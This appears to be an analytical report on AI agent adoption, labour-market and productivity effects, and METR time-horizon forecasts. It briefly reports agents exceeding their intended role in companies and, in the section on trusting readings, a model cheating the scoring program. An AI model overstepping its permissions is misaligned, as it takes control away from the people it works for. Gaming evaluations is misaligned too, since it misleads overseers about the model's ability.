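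The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey, which surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses.

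| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all firms (Kent Applied) | US businesses | AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, 250 or more employees (Willison) | US businesses | The same | 40.7% |
| FRED Blog | Nobody; payment records | Paying for any AI product | Over half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
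| Tinkoff and colleagues | Managers and staff in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

Only about 10% of the businesses in the Census survey answered last winter, and those that did may differ from the rest. The survey is still the best guide to the typical business. The figure for the typical office worker, who is more likely to have a large employer, is probably well above 24.6%.

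### From AI to agents

The figures in the table count chatbot use as AI use. Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about agents, which they defined as systems that can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. In organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. In smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

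The increase at large companies came mostly from those that had already been experimenting with agents. The share still experimenting fell from 25% to 16%, while the share not using agents at all fell only from 30% to 27%. Agents were most common in IT departments, but only 12% of all respondents reported scaling them there. A company can therefore be among the 40% because its programmers use agents, even if its accounts department does not.

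"Scaling" doesn't have a precise meaning, and estimates of use in production vary widely. Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 50% of agent projects are in production for limited uses and another 23% are in use across the enterprise. In *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them*, Ellison (2026) reports that Cisco found 85% of enterprises piloting agents and only 5% running them in production. The figures differ partly because Dynatrace counted projects and Cisco counted companies. Both vendors sell products for companies that have trouble with agents.

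In the McKinsey survey, about a quarter of the smaller organisations that use AI are scaling agents (22% out of nearly 90%). If the same were true of the 24.6% of US businesses that use AI in the Census survey, roughly 6% of all US businesses would be scaling agents. The true share is probably lower, because McKinsey's "smaller" category includes companies with revenue of several hundred million dollars, and the typical US business has a handful of employees.

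Companies' short-term plans to use AI have been realistic. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By October, the actual share was slightly above that range.

### Profit, costs and jobs in the McKinsey survey

Companies have scaled up their use of AI, but this has not yet led more of them to report higher profits from it. About 37% of respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said AI had any positive effect on their organisation's operating profit, roughly the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant, which was also unchanged. However, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

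These answers are compatible because saved time raises profit only if the company pays for fewer hours or uses the time well. People may also overestimate their own gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Many respondents can't trace a change in profit to AI, so the 37% figure reflects opinion rather than company accounts. Effects within departments are easier to see. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in service operations, including customer support, 38% reported lower costs there.

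One in five respondents said that running costs, including the charge for the text that models process, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Among the 6% who reported the largest gains, 18% had held back on coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of the other respondents. That fits the rising AI bill at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Even so, 60% of respondents expect to invest more in the coming year.

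Coding agents also let companies build software they would once have bought, though they then have to maintain it themselves. Among respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build its own with agents, and at technology companies the share was 41%. A company that dropped a $50-a-month add-on counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system, so the figure doesn't measure how much money software vendors have lost.

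Fewer respondents reported job cuts than had expected them. In the 2025 survey, 32% predicted that AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported such a reduction. Both figures are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how many jobs were cut. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Now 39% expect a reduction in the next year. If expectations prove as exaggerated as last time, about 17% will report one. Among US businesses generally, only 2.0% told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had reduced their employment, and slightly more said AI had increased it.

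Companies predicted their own adoption of agents fairly well but predicted its effect on jobs badly. A manager can decide to buy an agent, but needs months of using it to find out which jobs it makes unnecessary.

### Which tasks companies hand over

Each AI company can see only what its own customers' agents do. In Anthropic's study of about a million tool calls, software engineering made up nearly half, far more than any other field. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the share across all AI companies may be lower.

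Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that businesses that had connected Claude to their own software handed over whole tasks, with little back-and-forth, in 77% of cases. In the chat application, the share was about half. Connecting Claude to software suits work that arrives in a steady stream, such as sorting incoming complaints, because nobody has to retype the same request for each item.

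The Census data show less automation. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% use it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Two-thirds of AI-using firms use it only to assist people with their tasks. Of those that have replaced any tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. These results differ from Anthropic's 77% partly because a few companies with automated systems can generate as many model calls as thousands of offices where people ask AI for help with writing.

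### Putting an agent to work

Agents that do well in demonstrations often fail in real use. Suman Debnath, an engineer interviewed by the IEEE Computer Society, says this is because demonstrations take place under ideal conditions. Much of the work of adopting agents is preparing the company to use them under ordinary conditions.

A company first has to choose a process, and disputed invoices would be a reasonable choice. Dynatrace recommends starting with repeatable, supervised work and giving the agent more freedom once it works reliably. Many managers seem to agree. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025).

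The agent then needs its own account, which should let it read purchase orders and mark amounts as disputed but not change bank details or release payments. Lending it a clerk's login is quicker, but the agent can then do everything the clerk can, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them did what. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA in which nearly two-thirds of companies had seen an agent exceed its intended role. An account that can't release payments would prevent this more reliably than an instruction not to release them.

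Companies also have to record the unwritten rules that experienced clerks follow, such as how small a dispute has to be for the company to pay without contesting it. The clerks who know these rules have the least time to write them down.

Next, the company can test the agent on last year's disputes, after removing any later notes that reveal the clerk's answer. A good result still gives limited assurance. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose companies test agents or other AI features before release, 61% said that at least one had passed and then failed customers within the past year. Companies also don't always act on their tests. Harness, which sells software-release tools, found that 74% of organisations were confident their tests would catch a serious failure,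 but only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release.

When the agent starts handling live disputes, having clerks approve its drafts protects the company and provides evidence of how reliable the agent is. If clerks accept nearly every draft about sums under $100 without changes for two months, the company has some reason to stop requiring approval for those, but much less if the clerks have been approving drafts without reading them. According to a Dynatrace survey, people currently verify 69% of agents' decisions, and only 13% of respondents rely solely on fully autonomous agents.

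A log should record what the agent read, what it changed and who approved the change, so that a clerk can trace and reverse a mistake. It should also record spending, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill overnight. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises couldn't halt such spending as it happened.

So far the company has only used an agent to do a clerk's job. It may gain more by changing the process so that fewer disputes arise. In Tinkoff and colleagues' survey, nearly three-quarters of the respondents with the largest gains had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. The first group had only 92 people, and people who have just reorganised a department around AI have a motive to credit it with the profits. But the finding is easier to believe because Cabot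 Bank also got most of its staff reduction in cheque exceptions from reorganising the work.

Companies have more work to do when they switch to a newer model. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a VentureBeat survey had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of these, 70% said the change had taken at least a few weeks of additional engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% found it almost effortless. A new model may follow the company's written rules differently, so the company has to repeat its tests on old cases. Some companies will therefore keep an older model for a long time, so the scores of the best models in December 2026 overstate what agents in production can do.

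### Two deployments that went partly into reverse

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has the best-known agent in customer service. It announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time employees. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and 25% fewer came back with the same problem.

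In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. It kept the assistant, and later in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 employees. Klarna had therefore backed away from the idea that it could do almost entirely without people, but the assistant's share of the simple work kept growing.

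Klarna's early figures may have been accurate but still obscured poor service for customers with harder problems. If nine in ten customers ask when a payment is due, answering them quickly and correctly will improve the average even if the tenth customer's dispute over a fraudulent purchase isn't resolved.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut jobs before it knew how well its system worked. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope with them. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not assessed the roles properly and reversed the cuts.

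Both systems are much weaker than the agents of late 2026, so the cases are poor evidence of what agents can do now. They are more useful as warnings against acting too soon. Even with the systems they had, the companies could have found out first that some customers still wanted a person or that calls were still coming in.

### Did companies lose trust in agents within a month?

In August 2026, 56% of VentureBeat's respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards it within a year. Plumb reports that the figure was 75% in July. A fall of 19 percentage points in a month would be a remarkable loss of confidence, if it is real.

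Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two surveys. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to Renascence, and the August survey had 140, of whom about 118 worked at companies with agents. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 or 13 points.

But each survey drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, so the samples were not random. Other answers also changed quickly between surveys. The share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August, and the share fully trusting automated tests rose from 5% in June to 13% in July. Companies rarely change their tools or their minds that fast, so the surveys probably reached different kinds of company.

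Plumb considers one such difference. More of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%). This can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than average to do without human review in both months, so having more of them should have raised the figure. The share of these buyers willing to do without review also fell, from 88% to 61%. Other differences between the groups, such as industry or how long a company has used agents, could still explain the fall.

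VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found in June that 66% of 157 enterprises either already allowed unreviewed changes (34%) or were building towards allowing them (33%). If those figures include companies without agents, the matching August figures are 27% and 20%. Chance could then explain the fall from 34% to 27%, but not the fall from 33% to 20%. If June's figures cover only companies with agents, the August figures are 32% and 24%, and chance could explain both falls. In either case, there is little evidence that companies tightened restrictions on agents they already had.

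How much trust in agents a survey finds can depend heavily on its wording, and the same manager could easily give both of the following answers. In a survey by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems under specific conditions (RCPmag, 2026). In another survey, 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026).

VentureBeat reports that about a third of companies with autonomous agents let some of them change live systems without review, and only when the agent or the change is low-risk. Most of these changes are to code and settings, which are easier to undo than a letter sent to a supplier. This figure is more informative than the fall from 75% to 56% because it describes what companies already do.

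## Do employment and productivity figures show an effect yet?

National figures show no clear effect of AI on total employment, and any effect on productivity is still small. The most visible change is that employers in the United States and France have hired fewer young people for the jobs that AI could affect most. AI may well be part of the reason, but most of the change in the American figures happened before companies made much use of agents.

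### How researchers look for an effect

Payroll records don't show why a company decided not to hire a clerk, so economists estimate AI's effect indirectly. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. They then compare hiring, employment or pay in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) mainly uses an occupation score from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and as half if that would require extra software around the model. Bookkeepers score high and construction workers score low.

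A score like this measures what AI could do, not how much people use it. An accounts department that bans AI counts as just as exposed as one that uses it for half the work. The comparison is also misleading if something else affected exposed occupations at about the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed down. Either could have reduced the hiring of young programmers even if AI had no effect.

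### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed in November 2022).

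Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people in exposed jobs were not losing them more often, either. Firms simply hired fewer new ones.

The overall figures can look normal despite a large change for young people because the 19% shortfall applies to a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would equal at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, where total employment grew by 6%.

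Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms with records going back to 2018. They adjusted for one difference between the occupations at a time.

| Adjustment | Relative fall in employment, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
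| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points (could be due to chance) |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, although the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little. Over-hiring explains part of the fall since 2020, but probably not the part since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to about its old level by November 2022. If the end of a hiring boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

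Education is harder to rule out. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the data have few cases that could separate the effect of exposure from that of a degree. Adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. But if the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, the adjustment is right and the unadjusted figure is about twice as large as it should be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

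The most serious concern is that the sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2% in the ADP data but only 2.2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about the firms in the sample but may be much too high for the country.

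Some of the details do point towards AI. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and don't appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work. In occupations with few graduates, employment in exposed jobs fell behind for workers up to the age of 30, which suggests that a few years' experience protects clerks less than it protects lawyers.

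### France and Canada

A similar comparison, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

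That doesn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs, because fewer people also left their jobs. Suppose an accounts department has 100 clerks and ten leave each year. If it hires eight people instead of ten, hiring falls by 20% but headcount falls by only 2%. If only eight leave, headcount doesn't change. Bergeaud and colleagues also found that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. This is somewhat reassuring, but growing firms may adopt AI sooner, which could hide some job losses.

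Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics. This fits an earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which found that employment generally rose up to December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

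Researchers at the Bank of Canada found a pattern closer to the American one. Unemployed people had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while workers already in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as anyone else. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The time between those two measurements includes the pandemic and about three years before ChatGPT was released.

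A weak job market for young people in general, with some extra weakness in exposed occupations, would fit nearly all of these results. The two Canadian findings can both be true if employers still fill exposed jobs but more often choose people who already have one. It is still unclear how large the extra weakness is and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers could narrow the disagreement by applying the same exposure score, age range and period to payroll or tax records from all three countries. They would also need to know which firms use AI and for what. If the gap were just as wide at firms that hardly use AI, a cause other than AI would be more likely. This test would still be flawed, because firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, and a firm without AI may hire less because it is losing customers to one that uses it.

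### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money on data centres or when people who use AI produce more in an hour. The spending counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, even if nobody ever uses the data centres, so a rise in GDP from this spending is not evidence that AI makes office work more productive.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the spending's effect on GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The difference is mostly due to imports, which Furman assumes make up 75% of the extra spending. An imported server that costs $1 million adds $1 million to investment and subtracts the same amount from net exports, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. Rising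 share prices, which encourage people to spend, bring the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%. In the model, a fall in investment or share prices lowers GDP by roughly as much as an equal rise increases it, so most of this gain would disappear if the boom ended.

Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation, calling the signs of them "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, Furman had suggested in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so by Furman's estimate AI would account for roughly one-thirtieth of the growth.

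Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that there had been no AI miracle. He looked at total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. By that measure, the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from better ways of working, and the figure for 2026 was negative. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are closer to Furman's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect most of the transition to come later.

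Firms are somewhat more positive. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, 31% of the firms using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms that adopt AI are often more productive, but in April Statistics Canada linked their advantage to spending on innovation and to wider digital changes. A company that installs a new ledger system and an AI assistant in the same year can't easily tell which one saved time.

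Gains at some firms can also coincide with losses at others. Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI well, while most have yet to use it on a large scale. A third group has hired people to experiment with it, but the extra hours have not yet raised output, so measured productivity at these firms has fallen. Economists call a fall in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve. This pattern is a plausible reason to expect larger gains later, but a technology that never raised productivity would produce the same initial fall.

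### Agents or chatbots?

None of these studies separates the effects of agents from those of chatbots, but the timing of the American gap puts a rough limit on how much of it agents could have caused. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Agents were still rare then, even among programmers, and AI wrote very little of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied until about that time. Agents could therefore hardly have caused more than the four-point rise since then, to 19%. Even if they caused all of that rise, it would amount to about 0.25% of the jobs in the ADP sample.

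The gap also did not widen faster once agents spread. It grew by about 0.47 points a month up to July 2025 and by about 0.36 points a month over the next eleven months. It hardly shrank when the researchers left out computer occupations, where companies use agents most, though one would expect it to shrink if agents were the main cause.

Perhaps 6% of US businesses are scaling agents, so the effect of agents on total employment is probably too small for any national survey to detect. A company might still stop hiring juniors before it uses agents, because it expects agents to do the juniors' work in a year. Some early customer-service systems, such as Klarna's, also replaced work, though they weren't quite agents in today's sense.

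### How long a larger effect would take to appear

Suppose a company's agents make 20 of its 100 clerks unnecessary, and it cuts jobs only by not replacing people who leave. If 10% leave each year, it has 90 clerks after one year and 81 after two. If a quarter of companies did the same and the others didn't change, total clerical employment would fall by just under 5% in two years. Monthly payroll records could show a fall of that size fairly quickly, especially among new hires. The August 2026 study used ADP payroll data that ran to June, but its American Community Survey data stopped at 2024.

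A productivity effect would take longer to confirm because growth varies a lot from year to year. Furman expects AI to help raise annual productivity growth from about 1.5% to 2.5%, which would be a very large change for an economy. If ordinary yearly ups and downs have a standard deviation of σ points, an increase of d points becomes statistically distinguishable after about

n = (1.96σ/d)² years.

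If we assume σ = 1 for illustration, a full point of extra growth has only an even chance of being detected after about four years. Half a point takes about 15 years to reach the same chance. If growth rose at the start of 2027, the national figures would probably not confirm it before the end of 2030. Hiring of junior office staff is a much better place to look for an effect of agents by December 2029.

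## How are trends in agent ability projected forward?

Most projections of agents' ability start from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. The best agents' horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but estimates of its doubling time range from three to seven months. A horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% reliability in March 2026 would grow to about 130 hours by December 2029 if it doubled every seven months, and to about 3,700 hours if it doubled every four. Routine office work consists mostly of short tasks, so reliability and access to the right facts matter more than the length of task an agent can complete.

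Forecasters like the measure because ordinary test scores are hard to project. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast how the AIs of 2035 will score on a test hard enough for them, because no such test exists yet. Working time puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, so GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and had a horizon of two seconds, appears on the same chart as models that can do a day's work.

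### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR runs each agent about six times on every task, and a program scores each run as a success or a failure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* uses 228 tasks.

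Agents usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. If p is the probability that an agent completes a task of length t, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the agent's overall ability and β how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

and the horizon at any other reliability q is

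h_q = h₅₀ × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β).

This gives one point per model. METR plots the points against the models' release dates and fits an exponential,

h(m) = h(0) × 2^(m/d)

where m is the number of months since the start and d is the doubling time.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It did not use an S-curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off. That is a fair reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

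### The same agent at 50% and at 95%

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Suppose its 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, a round figure for illustration. Going from 12 hours to 1.5 halves the length three times and raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, so β = (ln 4)/3, or about 0.46. With t in hours, the curve becomes

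p/(1 − p) = (12/t)^(2/3).

| Reliability | Length of task the curve implies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

METR publishes only the 50% and 80% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be so short that reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring program is faulty on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. The last three rows of the table therefore show what the formula implies, which nobody has measured.

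METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some statistical support for this. It reanalyzes METR's data on 26 models and finds that using one β for all the models predicted unseen results better than giving each model its own. If β is the same for every model, the 99% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate.

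An agent that succeeds half the time can still save money if a clerk checks its work, as the disputed invoices showed, so the 50% horizon is useful for judging that kind of use. A company that wants to drop the check needs one of the higher success rates near the bottom of the table.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that it has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% predicted by the simple curve.

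### Doubling every four months or every seven

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting year of the trend. On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, it is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier set, it was 165 days for models since 2023.

The next table starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in March 2026, which is 21 months before December 2027 and 45 months before December 2029.

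| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (roughly the trend since 2019) | 12 hours | 130 hours |
| 4 months (roughly the trend since 2023) | 57 hours | 3,700 hours |
| 89 days (the trend since 2024) | 220 hours | 64,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the task lengths in the last column range from about three weeks to 32 years of work. It is hard to say what a single 32-year task would be.

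An error in the starting point multiplies every later figure by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the projection goes. A four-month doubling time gives a projection about 5 times as high as a seven-month one for December 2027, and about 28 times as high for December 2029. Starting from the 50% horizon instead of the 80% horizon multiplies every figure by 8. The choice of reliability level therefore matters more until about the middle of 2028, and the choice of doubling time matters more after that.

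Some people expect the faster growth to be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. AI companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post forecasts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027.

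### METR's newest measurements

The slowdown had not appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest results (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, so the 80% horizon in the example would reach 86 hours in December 2027 and 8,700 hours in December 2029.

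The new results are a rough check on the two main projections. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and OpenAI released Astra in September. Over those seven months, the slower rate would have raised the horizon to 24 hours and the faster one to 40, which is a working week. The new results fit the faster rate slightly better. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR measured the two models on different sets of tasks. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

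METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. When it asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers to use, the researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. But there are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so there is no estimate of the doubling time for judgement.

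### How far to trust the readings

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. By the spring, the most capable agents had essentially saturated the set, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Agents that pass nearly every task leave too few failures to show where their ability ends.

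Thin data were also a problem before that. The best agents of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in that range in the original set.

The human times also contain errors. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that people in the original study could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR averaged only the successful times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

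The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because multiplying all the task lengths by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, for example, the recorded times for the long tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

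Equal steps on the chart differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but they warn that tasks longer than the present ones, which stop at about 30 hours, may not follow the same pattern. A projection of 3,700 hours assumes that the pattern holds for tasks more than a hundred times longer than any METR used to establish it.

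Cheating, which means satisfying the scoring program without doing the work, can change a measurement more than any of these factors. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough that METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates of the model's 50% horizon as robust. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At one doubling every four months, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take a year and a half.

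### From software tasks to office work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can score. Nearly all of them involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the quality of the whole result.

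METR timed skilled people who were new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than of someone who has done the job for years. If an experienced clerk settles a dispute in ten minutes and a temporary worker needs an hour, the dispute counts as an hour on METR's scale. An agent with a one-hour horizon could then replace only ten minutes of that clerk's time.

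METR also doesn't add separate tasks together. A clerk who settles 40 disputes in a week has done 40 one-hour tasks, not one 40-hour task. Most routine office tasks are already shorter than the best agents' 50% horizon, so lengthening it further does little for them. Higher reliability on short tasks would help much more. If the illustrative curve holds and all horizons double every seven months, the 95% horizon rises from 9 minutes in March 2026 to about 70 minutes in December 2027 and 12 hours in December 2029, when the 99% horizon reaches about an hour. Even this slow trend would make agents very reliable at most clerical tasks by the end of 2029, provided that the tasks were as tidy as METR's and the agent had all the facts.

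Figures from two AI companies suggest that this proviso matters a lot. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) analysed data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. As Faisal reports it, the analysis put the 80% horizon on this real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Starting from 1.5 hours in March, a four-month doubling time gives about 4 hours by September, which is 16 times OpenAI's figure and 28 times Google's. Part of the gap may arise because staff who know a project well finish quickly, and because some of the tasks they set may have been impossible.

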